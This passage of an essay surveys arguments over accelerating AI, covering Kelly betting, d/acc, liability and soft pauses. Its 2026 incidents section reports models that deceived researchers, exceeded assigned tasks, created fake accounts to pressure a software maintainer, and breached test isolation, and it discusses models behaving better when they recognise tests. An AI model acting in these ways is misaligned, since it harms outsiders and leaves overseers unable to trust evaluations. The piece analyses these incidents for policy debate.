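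He also pointed out that a hundred million people had signed up for ChatGPT and that, as far as he knew, it had killed nobody. He proposed reserving the phrase "dangerous alignment failure" for cases where an AI harms an actual person or helps someone commit fraud or something similar. He feared that if researchers used it for every rude chatbot, the public would stop listening before the serious problems arrived.

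Aaronson treats extinction differently from ordinary harms. He defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that the person would accept in return for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He says his own might be as high as 2%. One reader replied that nobody could reasonably put the risk from AI below 30%, so Aaronson should oppose AI. That conclusion follows only for people who accept the reader's figure, and Aaronson did not estimate the risk himself.

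Two per cent is high compared with the limit set by Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the project to build the first atomic bomb. He resolved to stop if the chance of the bomb setting fire to the atmosphere came out above about three in a million, according to an interview he later gave the novelist Pearl Buck. Aaronson's limit is more than six thousand times higher, though he was accepting the risk in return for something better than a bomb. The project's physicists could also calculate their risk, and the result was reassuring, but nobody knows how to do the equivalent calculation for superintelligence.

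Aaronson expected some warning, because an AI able to destroy the world would first become impressive enough to prove theorems that people cannot. One of his examples was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. A proof found with AI settled it in November 2026. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a later post about a book of that name, Aaronson recalls that around 2008 he thought Yudkowsky's fears were comically premature, and he grants that AI is now transforming the world in some of the ways Yudkowsky predicted. In 2023 he was still not fully convinced, and his post *Why am I not terrified of AI?* asked why he did not accept the scenario in which an unaligned AI turns everyone to goo.

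### The Kelly rule

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, answered Aaronson in March 2023 with *Kelly Bets on Civilization*. He accepts the nuclear example and thinks cheap energy, clean air and an end to global warming would have been worth one or two more Chernobyls. He makes similar complaints about the rules that block new housing. But he argues that AI does not belong with these cases. To explain why, he uses a rule that the physicist John Kelly published in 1956 for deciding how much money to risk on a favourable bet.

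If p is the chance of winning and b is the profit on each dollar staked, the share of one's wealth to stake is

f = p − (1 − p) ÷ b

With a 60% chance of winning at even odds, f is 0.6 − 0.4, or 20%. A win then multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. Since about 60% of bets win in the long run, wealth typically grows by a factor of 1.2^0.6 × 0.8^0.4 ≈ 1.02 per bet, or about 2%.

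Here is how a gambler with $1,000 does after ten such bets:

| Share staked each time | Average result | Most likely result (six wins, four losses) | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,219 | $1,162 | None |
| 20% | $1,480 | $1,223 | None |
| 40% | $2,159 | $976 | None |
| 100% | $6,192 | $0 | 99.4% |

Staking everything has by far the highest average, but all of it comes from the 0.6% of gamblers who win ten times in a row and finish with just over a million dollars. Everyone else finishes with nothing. Even the gambler who stakes 40% will probably end up slightly poorer, though every bet was in his favour. The timid gambler in the top row also does worse than he could have, and this is Alexander's complaint about the regulators.

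Alexander compares civilisation to a gambler and each new technology to a bet. A reactor accident, a failed drug or a crime wave destroys part of what a society has, but the survivors still have the people, money and knowledge to make the next bet. The losses can be enormous. Alexander counts research that makes coronaviruses more dangerous among the bets that went badly, although several of his readers objected that covid more likely came from an animal market. Whatever its origin, the pandemic killed many millions of people but left a world that could develop vaccines within a year. Extinction would take the whole bankroll, as would the permanent subjugation of humanity. Bostrom's grid draws a similar line between endurable and terminal harms, but Alexander's analogy adds a reason to refuse the terminal ones even when the odds look good.

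Alexander illustrates the danger with a world that makes ten bets like AI, each with a 50% chance of ending everything. That world has one chance in 1,024 of surviving them all. Many readers protested that he had made up the 50%, and the result does depend on it. At Aaronson's 2% per bet, a civilisation would survive ten bets about 82% of the time, and ruin would become more likely than not only after 35. If each new generation of the most powerful models were a separate bet, the industry could get through 35 fairly quickly.

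### Objections to the gambling argument

Anti-nuclear activists also thought they were preventing the end of the world. Several of Alexander's readers therefore argued that he begged the question by saying that nuclear power risked only a limited loss while AI risks everything. He relies on hindsight to know that the activists were wrong.

This is a good objection to relying on anyone's sense of alarm, but it is weaker against people who look at mechanisms. Engineers in the 1970s could estimate how much radioactive material a reactor held and how far it might spread, and a meltdown could not plausibly have killed everyone. Nuclear war was a more serious fear, but it required weapons, which governments were building anyway. There is no comparable upper limit on the damage from superintelligence, though that does not show the damage would be unlimited. Alexander's argument therefore still depends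 on the case for existential risk, which the Kelly rule cannot supply.

Other readers answered that refusing a technology is also a gamble. AI might help with climate change, pandemics or an asteroid, so a world that gives it up could be risking everything on not needing it. This argument has some merit, but a society that refuses a technology can usually adopt it later. Countries that turned away from nuclear reactors in the 1980s can build them now, and some are doing so. Their caution led to many deaths, which cannot be undone, but by Alexander's own test this was a loss humanity could survive. Waiting to build superintelligence would be a worse gamble only if something else were likely to destroy humanity in the meantime, and Toby Ord's estimates do not support that.

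The comparison with gambling breaks down because a gambler can leave the casino, but if one country gives up AI, another may build it anyway, and a single developer's failure could destroy everyone. Until quite recently, civilisations could fail separately, as when Rome collapsed without bringing down China. Like Shane Legg's point about careful developers, the possibility that others will continue is an argument against stopping alone, but not against an agreement to stop.

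The critics' best point is that stakes come in degrees. Developers build AI one system at a time, first a chess program, then an image generator, then a chatbot, so a follower of Kelly would make small bets, watch how they turn out and increase them while they go well. Alexander can accept this for chess programs and chatbots. But the stake in Kelly's formula is the amount the gambler could lose, which has little to do with the size of the project. A small team with a very capable system could put everyone at risk. The stake may also rise gradually from one model to the next, without anyone being able to tell when it reaches 100%. Professional gamblers who are unsure of their odds commonly stake half or less of what Kelly's formula recommends, and uncertainty about the size of the stake is a reason for similar restraint.

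The last dispute is mathematical. Kelly's formula suits a person who values each doubling of wealth equally, which means that the value of wealth is logarithmic. Someone who values the second million as much as the first should stake everything every time. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried came close to this position in a 2022 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. He said he would, with some caveats, accept a 51% chance of doubling the world against a 49% chance of losing it. The world would have about a one in 840 chance of surviving ten such bets.

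Some of Alexander's defenders reply that the rule assumes nothing about anyone's values. If two gamblers make the same long series of bets, the one who follows Kelly will almost certainly finish ahead of one who consistently stakes a different share. That theorem applies to long series, but humanity might bet on superintelligence only once. The reply also assumes a preference for being almost certainly ahead over being richer on average.

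The logarithm can also make the Kelly rule too cautious, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Someone who applied the rule literally to human survival would refuse a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction in exchange for curing every disease, and hardly anyone would agree with them. The rule therefore explains well why a civilisation should not keep gambling with its existence, but it cannot determine whether Aaronson's 2% is too high for a single bet, because that requires an estimate of what the bet would win.

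### One dial or many

In *The Dial of Progress*, published in June 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter about AI, offered a theory of why clever people who love progress refused to make an exception for superintelligence. He admired both Andreessen and Cowen and was baffled by how weak he found their arguments. He suggested that they saw public debate as a struggle over a single dial, which people turn up to build more of everything or down to add permits and vetoes everywhere. On this view, any talk of AI killing people, however careful, also turns the dial down for houses, power stations and medicines, so a supporter of progress should simply cheer AI on.

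Mowshowitz takes the theory half seriously because he saw something similar during the covid pandemic. The sensible policy was to weigh each measure separately, but most people joined a side that wanted either more restrictions or fewer. He concedes that if there really were only one dial, he would turn it up about as high as it would go, even though he thinks AI might kill everyone. He expects prosperous people with something to look forward to would make better decisions about AI and feel less need to stake all their hopes on it.

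But he does not think the dial is quite that simple. Even during the pandemic, people who cared about details got some of the rules changed, such as those on masks and on meeting outdoors. The history of nuclear technology also supports him. Aaronson notes that governments chose in the 1960s not to make nuclear explosives a normal tool for jobs such as moving rivers. (He is wrong that nobody ever tried, since the Soviet Union set off more than a hundred civilian nuclear explosions, the last in 1988.) The world gave up the explosives and kept hundreds of reactors, so it was able to control the two separately, though fear of the bomb certainly made reactors harder to build.

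Mowshowitz proposed that people worried about extinction campaign for more housing, energy and medical research, and for everyday uses of AI. In return, the enthusiasts would stop dismissing the danger, or at least not discuss it in public, and would help find narrow measures against it. He also liked Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that developers spend about as much on keeping AI safe as on making it more powerful.

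Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company whose goal is to automate work, raises a harder problem for the two-dial plan. He thinks people cannot keep the benefits of AI without the danger, because both come from the same ability. A program such as AlphaFold helps with one step of medical research, but new treatments also need factories, trials and supply chains. General-purpose agents could work on all of these, but they are also what people worried about extinction fear most.

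If he is right, the exception in partial accelerationism means giving up substantial progress to reduce the risk. How much depends on where the line falls. Agents that do office work under supervision may bring a large part of the economic benefit without being able to overpower anyone, and the exception need cover only systems beyond that point.

### Do technologies become safe through use?

In 2026 Barnett made his own case for speed from a different piece of history, arguing that technologies have rarely become safe because people paused to think about them or tested them in laboratories. Aeroplanes, cars, lifts, electrical wiring and anaesthesia became safer because millions of people used them, things went wrong and engineers fixed the next version. He believes that AI is following the same path, since models have become better at doing what users want and keeping to their guidelines,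 and that a pause would mostly interrupt this learning from use.

Flying is his best example. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculate that one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Thinking alone, without flying, could not have made air travel about 39 times safer in half a century.

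But the aviation industry also learned by grounding aircraft. In 1954, two Comets, the first jet airliners in service, broke up over the Mediterranean within three months. The authorities grounded the fleet, and investigators put a fuselage in a tank of water and varied the pressure until the metal cracked. The Comet did not carry passengers again until 1958. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed, and airlines kept flying the type. A second crashed five months later for much the same reason, bringing the deaths to 346. Regulators then grounded it, in the United States for 20 months. Flying revealed the faults in both aircraft, but fixing them involved a pause and some laboratory work.

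Learning this way also requires survivors, which is why Alexander's exception matters. It requires early failures that resemble the worst one, too. Engineers can learn from one Comet breaking up over the sea what would happen to the next, but they can learn little from a chatbot's bad legal advice about an agent that hides its aims until it can act on them safely. Such an agent would look well behaved until it was too late. Barnett replies that he sees no evidence of such deception in current models, only the logical possibility of it.

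OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model for months in 2019 because it feared misuse. It then released the full model, no disaster followed, and people have mocked such warnings ever since. Alexander later compared these warnings to a doctor's warning that a new drug will be poisonous at some dose. The doctor has not been proved wrong if the patient takes a little, then a little more, and stays well.

Nor is the doctor entitled to ignore the results for ever. Suppose someone is 90% sure that one of the next ten steps in AI capability will be catastrophic, thinks each of the ten equally likely, and gives a 10% chance to all ten being safe. (The figures are only an illustration.)

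| Steps taken safely | Chance that a catastrophic step still lies ahead | Chance that the very next step is the catastrophic one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% |
| 5 | 82% | 16% |
| 9 | 47% | 47% |

Each safe step is evidence against the danger, so the middle column falls. The right-hand column rises because, if the danger is real, there are fewer steps left at which it could appear. Accelerationists are right that their opponents should become less confident as models keep proving harmless, but the opponents can also be right to become more nervous about the next model. Someone who began with only a 10% suspicion would still put the risk at the last step at about 1%, so the two sides' estimates remain far apart after the same safe record.

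One of Alexander's readers also argued for using AI, suggesting that if millions of people have spent years fending off bad behaviour from slightly weaker AIs, they and their own AIs might be able to stop a slightly stronger one. That could work if capability rises in small steps and the defenders' AIs are trustworthy. Both conditions are uncertain, and recent tests mainly concern whether AIs are trustworthy.

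### Incidents and tests in 2026

Events in September 2026 weakened Barnett's claim that models improve as developers gain experience. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short on safety. OpenAI had launched its predecessor only weeks earlier. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the new model was supposed to be much better at working without human help, but in internal tests it ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

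Accelerationists can fairly point out that OpenAI found the problem itself and held back a valuable product without a new law. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the caution seems to have delayed users only briefly. But OpenAI found the problem in laboratory testing, before anyone outside the company had used the model, and Barnett thinks this kind of learning matters least. The case also shows that a newer model can behave worse than the one it replaces.

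The most closely studied failure of the year happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents built on models from both Anthropic and OpenAI had misbehaved. The worst case involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to AISI (2026), the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project during a cybersecurity exercise and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

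The incident is poor evidence of how often an ordinary user's assistant will attack someone, because the test conditions were unusual. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tests models with some safety filters off and internet access on to find out what they can do. Cyber Daily adds that a set-up mistake left the exercise with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods, and that the testers had not thought they needed to forbid such behaviour in models with alignment training. Even under these conditions, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in only nine of 43 runs.

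It is better evidence about what the model does when a task is hard and nobody has ruled out the harmful route. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but weaker results in other companies' models. This is more than the bare logical possibility that Barnett describes, but well short of a model with a secret long-term plan.

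AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less often, as someone who believes in learning by use would predict. But those models more often said they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

Suppose an old model attacks in 30% of test runs and a new one in only 10%. If the new model behaves the same way everywhere, it is three times safer. But it might also reach 10% by recognising 80% of the runs as tests, never attacking in those, and attacking in half of the others. It would then be more dangerous than the old model in real use. AISI's results don't show which is closer to the truth. Awareness can also lead a model to attack, since Mythos 5 used the idea that it was in a simulation as an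 excuse to do so. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to count bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model believes that nothing is real.

People have to notice warnings before they can learn from them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models got into real outside systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three. The fourth, from January, went unnoticed until August, when the company came across it while preparing files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It told everyone affected and published the results, much as an airline regulator would want. AISI has stopped leaving the internet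 on by default in its cyber tests. These are real lessons from experience, but they have mostly made the test environments safer, which is easier than changing what the models will try to do.

METR's judgement, published in October, is the most useful evidence on whether deployment has made AI safer. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the report considers three routes to catastrophe: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had raised its rating of the first risk from "very low" to "low", and METR's best guess was that "low" was correct for July 2026. This supports the view that today's models are not about to end the world, and it is a reason to lower estimates of the immediate danger.

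METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Further harmless use of current models will not resolve METR's doubts, and more capable models would remove the main thing that now keeps the risk low.

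## From November 2023: speeding up defence first

Vitalik Buterin replied to Andreessen in "My techno-optimism", which Fortune reported was 10,000 words long. The essay pleased people who agreed about little else. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024, thought it might be the only thing that both Andreessen and an account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes had ever recommended on Twitter. Wiblin also offered the cynical explanation that Buterin had told each side it was right without choosing between them. Buterin took a clearer position in January 2025, when he supported liability law and described a way to restrict the world's AI chips in an emergency.

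### Why he makes an exception for superintelligence

Buterin starts from a chart of life expectancy over the past century. The world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward show up as dips, but the gains from better food, sanitation and medicine outweigh each of them. He therefore thinks that delaying technology by even a decade is extremely harmful, and he agrees with e/acc that American drug regulators are too slow.

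Buterin disagrees with e/acc about why things went well. He argues that one generation of technology often causes a problem that the next one fixes, but only because people decide to fix it, and he gives the "techno-capital machine" no credit for this. Governments signed a treaty to save the ozone layer, and solar panels became cheap after decades of public concern about the climate led engineers and funders to work on them.

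People can make such repairs only if some of them survive. Buterin writes that even the worst cases of climate change, an artificial pandemic or a nuclear war would leave many "islands of civilization" to rebuild, whereas a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors, even on Mars. He still takes the other disasters seriously, and cites research suggesting that climate change could cause a hundred million extra deaths by 2100.

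Buterin's line between ordinary harm and existential risk is weakest for pandemics. Someone designing a disease could combine traits that rarely occur together in nature, such as a high death rate and a long period without symptoms. Toby Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over the century, roughly thirty times his figure for either nuclear war or climate change. Buterin's reason for making an exception probably applies to some kinds of biology too.

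Two of Buterin's other fears do not involve extinction. One is that robot armies and automated surveillance would remove a check on rulers, who have always needed soldiers and officials who could refuse to obey. OpenAI was serving more than a hundred million customers with about 500 employees, and he worries that 500 people, or a board of five, could run a country the same way, with no distant province where opponents could regroup. The other is that even a friendly superintelligence would reduce people to pets. To illustrate how hard it would be to stay in control of one, he asks readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old, and expects that most adults could talk the child into signing a paper to free them.

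In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) finds this plausible but incomplete, because chess programs have been far better than people for years and people still run the chess world. That example is somewhat reassuring about specialised tools, but less so about a system that can make plans outside the game.

In 2023, Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI at around 10%. The following spring he told 80,000 Hours that he had lowered his estimate to 8% or 9%, partly because the past year's progress had felt smaller than the previous year's. That reason no longer holds, given the acceleration Amodei describes in 2026. Wiblin, whose own estimate was similar, called 8% almost the most inconvenient number to have. A person would hurry at one in 10,000 and stop at one in two, but at 8% it is hard to know what to do.

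### The defence test

Buterin's answer was d/acc. The "d" stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and "differential", the last taken from Bostrom's idea of differential technological development. Buterin asks whether each technology makes it easier to attack people or to protect them, and he prefers protection that people can use without depending on a central authority. His model is Switzerland, where mountains made invasion hard and self-government easy, in contrast to the open steppe, where he says people had to conquer or be conquered.

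He sorts defences into four classes:

| Class | Threat | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | War, disaster, broken supply chains | Satellite internet, local production of essentials |
| Biological | Natural and engineered disease | Air filters, wastewater monitoring, fast vaccines |
| Cyber | Intruders whom everyone would recognise as attackers | Security chips in phones, hardened operating systems |
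| Information | Deception, where people disagree about who is deceiving whom | Community Notes, prediction markets |

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on Twitter, shows how the last class can work without a central judge. Users write corrections, and the system displays those that win approval from people across the political spectrum.

Buterin differs most from other people who fear extinction in his support for decentralisation. Many of their plans give one organisation control of advanced AI, and he expects such an organisation to become a small world government. He polled his followers on three platforms on whether they would rather see one group monopolise advanced AI for a decade or see it delayed by a decade for everyone. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. Nielsen points out that people who follow the founder of a cryptocurrency are bound to dislike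 central control, so the polls are weak evidence about anyone else.

Nielsen's more serious objection is that most technologies can serve both attack and defence. Countries with nuclear weapons describe them as defensive, and a government could let people die by withholding a vaccine, even though a vaccine isn't a weapon. Buterin concedes that the distinction is unclear, but compares "defence" to "freedom", which is also a useful idea even though people keep arguing about what it covers.

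That reply works for air filters, but less well for a program that finds flaws in other software, because the program helps whoever uses it first. It is a defence if software companies get it a month before criminals do and customers install the repairs, but criminals who get it first can use it as a weapon. So applying the test to many AI tools also requires specifying who will have them and when.

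### An example: clean indoor air

*d/acc* (2025), Buterin's sequel to the first essay, contains a short story set in 2042, when a new virus is spreading. Most buildings already filter their air, and within a day people can update a pocket tester to detect the virus. About 60% of them wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. The outbreak is over in two months. Twenty years earlier, the same disease might have been five times worse than covid.

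The story is more plausible than it may sound. Engineers estimate the chance that one infectious person in a room will infect another with the Wells–Riley equation:

P = 1 − e^(−qbt ÷ Q)

Here q is the number of infectious doses the sick person breathes out per hour, b is the volume of air the other person breathes in per hour, t is the number of hours they share the room, and Q is the volume of clean air that enters per hour, through a window or a filter. In a classroom with q = 50, b = 0.5 cubic metres, t = 4 hours and Q = 200 cubic metres, each pupil's risk is 39%, so a sick child would infect about ten of 25 classmates. With four times as much clean air, the risk falls to 12%, and the child would infect about three.

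Small changes like this matter because infections multiply. Suppose that each case of a new disease leads to four more, that filters halve this number across a whole city, and that the 60% who follow the testing routine cut their own spreading by nine-tenths. All of these figures are invented. Starting from 1,000 cases, and ignoring the immunity that people acquire along the way, ten rounds of infection would go like this:

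| Defence | People infected by each case | New cases in the tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | Over a billion |
| Filters only | 2 | About a million |
| Testing routine only | 1.84 | About 445,000 |
| Both | 0.92 | About 430 |

Neither measure stops the epidemic alone, but together they push the reproduction number below one, and the epidemic dies out. The filters also work before anyone has identified the virus, whether it arose naturally or was released by terrorists, and nobody can use one to hurt people. They do little for two friends talking face to face, so halving transmission across a city may be optimistic. They also do nothing against a disease that spreads through food or water.

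### Who pays for defence

Nielsen explains that companies do too little to provide clean air because safety is often a public good. People benefit from it whether or not they pay, so markets undersupply it. The makers of covid vaccines kept almost none of the value they created, and he thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times the profit. He found that Buterin's essay appeals to developers' values but doesn't explain how to change the market.

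Buterin's main answer is new ways of funding public goods. He helped develop quadratic funding, in which a sponsor tops up small donations so that a project's total equals the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts. A project with a hundred donors of $1 each gets (100 × 1)², or $10,000, while a project with one donor of $100 gets $100. In practice, sponsors have limited budgets and scale these sums down. The formula rewards broad support over rich backers. Buterin admits that it can become a popularity contest where projects campaign for attention and unglamorous but essential software gets nothing.

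In one funding round, he let donors pay to take money away from projects they thought harmful, and many participants hated it. He concluded that decentralised groups are much better at rewarding good things than at stopping bad ones. This is a serious limitation for d/acc, since protecting people from superintelligence may require stopping harmful activity.

Defensive acceleration has nevertheless attracted funding. Balvi, a fund that grew out of a 2021 windfall of Shiba Inu cryptocurrency, has paid for vaccine research, cheap tests and early detection of epidemics, on condition that the results are open source. In 2024 the startup incubator Entrepreneur First opened a defensive-acceleration programme that pays founders' living costs for twelve weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000 in each company. In November 2024 Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference, included a one-day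 d/acc summit on subjects from biodefence to cryptocurrency security.

In *d/acc*, Buterin reports progress on open-source vaccines, medical imaging and privacy-preserving identity documents, but he does not estimate how many infections or break-ins were prevented. Some of the successes he lists, such as Community Notes and prediction markets, began before d/acc had a name and did not depend on its money. He also says that the leading projects in most of its fields are still proprietary. On this evidence, d/acc funding has produced useful prototypes and connected people who had been working separately, but it has not yet been shown to make the world measurably safer.

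### Liability and the soft pause

The criticism Buterin took most seriously came from AI safety researchers. They told him his plan would be fine if strong AI were fifty years away, but that if AGI was three years away and superintelligence three years after that, people would also have to slow the dangerous work down. Buterin admitted that his first essay had offered only vague appeals on this point.

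He first proposed liability, which would let victims sue for the damage an AI causes. He would start with users, because they decide what a system does and, if they might have to pay, would demand tools that stay under their control. But many users could never pay for a catastrophe, so he would extend liability to the companies that offer AI as a service and to those that build it. He also suggested holding people liable if an AI hijacks their equipment and uses it to do catastrophic harm, which would give hospitals and power companies a reason to fix their security.

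He prefers this to rules based on how much a model costs to train, such as California's SB 1047. He disagreed with critics who claimed the bill threatened open-source developers. But the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained an excellent model for about $6 million, far below the bill's threshold, and developers were moving their spending from training models to running them.

Liability works best for harms that people can recover from. A company that expects to pay for a data breach will spend money to avoid one. The threat of a lawsuit is a much weaker deterrent to causing extinction, after which nobody could sue, or damage that far exceeds what the company is worth. A firm worth $100 billion can lose only $100 billion, whether its AI causes that much damage or a thousand times more. Armies, which Buterin considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster, usually can't be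 sued.

If he became convinced that liability was not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He calls this a soft pause. Manufacturers would put a secure component into every industrial AI chip, and the chip would stop unless it received a new signature each week from each of three international bodies. At least one of those bodies would have no military ties. The same signatures would unlock every chip in the world, so no government could switch off its rivals' machines and keep its own running. The scheme would not apply to consumer laptops.

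If the world's AI computing power triples every year, cutting it by 90% would set it back about two years, and cutting it by 99% about four, although better software would recover some of the loss. Buterin thinks a year of emergency effort could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work.

Buterin's design would limit everybody equally, which avoids the usual objection that careful countries would fall behind careless ones. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had instead proposed that the United States race to a decisive lead and then more or less force China to accept limits. But each of the three bodies in Buterin's design could stop the world's AI by refusing to sign, so a government that took control of one could use that threat to extract concessions from everyone else. The locks would also have to be in the chips years before the emergency, and the system is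 useful only if people recognise the emergency when it comes. METR's doubts about whether Anthropic would detect a rising risk apply here too.

### Is this still accelerationism?

Buterin says d/acc is a subspecies of e/acc, only more selective. This is fair for vaccines, solar power, secure software and brain implants, which he wants to arrive sooner, but misleading for the most capable AI. He would switch off most of the world's AI chips in an emergency, which is not a milder form of Verdon's position. In 2023 he also wondered whether a ban on extremely advanced AI research, perhaps with an exception for medicine, might be more popular than licensing it.

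A soft pause would also stop most medical AI along with everything else, because the lock works the same way on chips that design drugs as on chips that train a dangerous model. Buterin accepts this, which he could not do if he thought speed always came first. He remains a partial accelerationist because he wants the lock built but not used until there are clear signs of danger, and because he expects technology, including AI, to get people through what comes afterwards. In practice, someone who wants to slow AI and speed up drug approval would agree with him on almost every policy.

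### When defence might not be enough

Buterin argues that an AI trying to take over would have to hack computers, release a disease or manipulate people, so better defences in each area would make its task harder. In July 2025 he made this argument against *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which a superintelligence wipes out humanity with biological weapons. He objected that the scenario assumes the AI makes astonishing progress for years while the defenders barely improve. The objection is a good one if the defenders have trustworthy AI of nearly the same strength.

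He is less sure that they will. A popular proposal, which he calls "polytheistic AI", is to let many people and companies own powerful systems so that none can dominate. He told 80,000 Hours that this balance might not last if AIs improve themselves. If two AIs both double in strength every year, one that starts 10% ahead stays 10% ahead. But if each AI's growth rate rises in proportion to its strength, then by the time the weaker one has grown tenfold, the stronger one has grown a hundredfold and is eleven times as strong.

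His experience with Ethereum supports this view. One program, Prysm, once ran more than 70% of the network's validators, the computers that confirm transactions. The community needed deliberate effort to bring that share below 45%, and nobody could make such an effort against machines more powerful than everyone involved.

Making AI widely available also makes its harmful uses more widely available. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, describes an exercise run by the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group. Participants asked two versions of Meta's freely available Llama 2 model how to obtain the virus behind the 1918 flu pandemic. The ordinary version mostly refused. A version that somebody had retrained to remove its restrictions gave some participants nearly all the key information. Nielsen notes that they could have found it in other ways, though more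 slowly, and Llama 2 is very weak by current standards. Still, the exercise shows that a model's refusals offer little protection once anybody can retrain it.

Buterin would regulate the largest models and exempt those that run on ordinary home computers, since privacy and independence are the main benefits of open models and only small ones offer them. But he also expects laptops to match today's supercomputers within about five years, so the exemption would eventually cover the systems he fears unless it were narrowed.

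Nielsen raises the deeper problem of "recipes for ruin", simple instructions that an ordinary person or small group could follow cheaply to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen thinks people will probably find some eventually, and that superintelligence would speed up the search. He gives the example of scientists who accidentally made mousepox far deadlier. Others then refined the change until the virus killed even vaccinated mice. Some recipes might be "dominant", meaning no plausible defence would stop them.

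Nielsen considers d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist. If they do, he calls it a good start that leaves out the main task, which is to avoid discovering them. Solving alignment would not be enough, because a perfectly obedient superintelligence could give a recipe to a doomsday cult. Looking for dominant recipes risks finding one, so evidence about whether they exist will stay limited. That risk is a reason to restrict a few kinds of research, such as work on making viruses deadlier, but a poor reason to restrict science in general, which also supplies the defences.

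In the long term, Buterin hopes that people will merge with AI, first through better tools, then through brain implants, and perhaps finally by copying their minds into computers. Wiblin doubts that this can work. He argues that a human brain might only slow a superintelligence down, just as a live bird would not help an aeroplane cross the Atlantic faster. Buterin replies that intelligence is harder to specify than flight, and that developers already build AI out of human writing. He concedes that competition might eventually eliminate the human part. Nielsen adds that enhanced people could also discover recipes for ruin.

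Nielsen himself proposes "coceleration", which means speeding up safety along with capability, including the kinds of safety that companies have no commercial reason to supply. He suggests taxing dangerous AI much as governments tax carbon, but admits the tax would be very hard to set because a model's worst abilities may not be visible when it goes on sale.

### Sympathy for e/acc, and fear of where it leads

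The economist Samuel Hammond reached a partly accelerationist position from the opposite direction. Writing for the Foundation for American Innovation in January 2024, he said that he takes extinction seriously because of his affinity with e/acc, since nothing in its theory gives humans a special place. Like other critics, he rejects the founders' step from physics to ethics. He gives the example that AIs could rearrange the solar system into one enormous, intricate crystal, which would be highly ordered but useless to anyone.

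Hammond expects AI to change society the way water freezes, starting at scattered points and spreading until everything is solid. He doubts that the danger will come from a single all-powerful machine. Instead, millions of sensible local decisions to use AI could add up to a world that nobody chose or can reverse. Buterin's test would miss this, because each product might look harmless when judged separately. Hammond is somewhat hopeful because he thinks physics allows many possible outcomes, so people may still influence which one they get.

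### Speeding up AI for the sake of safety

Some people who fear AI have wanted to speed part of it up for that very reason. Hobbhahn and Räuker, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that uses data from 2021, set out four views among people concerned with safety:

- Anything that brings powerful AI closer is bad.
- Some acceleration is acceptable as a side effect of alignment research, especially if it makes safe models good enough for everyone to adopt.
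- Careful developers should lead the field so that they can decide who gets the strongest technology.
- Once alignment is solved, faster is better.

They did not think any of the first three was clearly better, and said that very few people in their community held the fourth. They thought safety researchers would have no reason to hurry if everybody in AI worked on safety. But by their rough count, only about one AI paper in a hundred was about safety (533 out of 35,000 to 47,000).

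The second view applies to much of what AI companies call safety work. Teaching a chatbot to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell, and the sales pay for a stronger successor. Nielsen thinks this effect is large enough that alignment research on its own may bring the danger closer. He is right that the work has both effects, but if companies will build the stronger model anyway, it is better for someone to have studied how to control it.

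Another argument for speed is that it would leave less of a hardware overhang, the surplus of computing power that McAleese warned a pause could create. If chip supplies triple each year and developers stop training for two years, they can restart with nine times as much computing power. Sam Altman made this argument for OpenAI in February 2023, writing that developing AGI sooner might allow a slower, safer transition. A year later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was seeking trillions of dollars to expand chip production, which would add to the surplus he had warned about.

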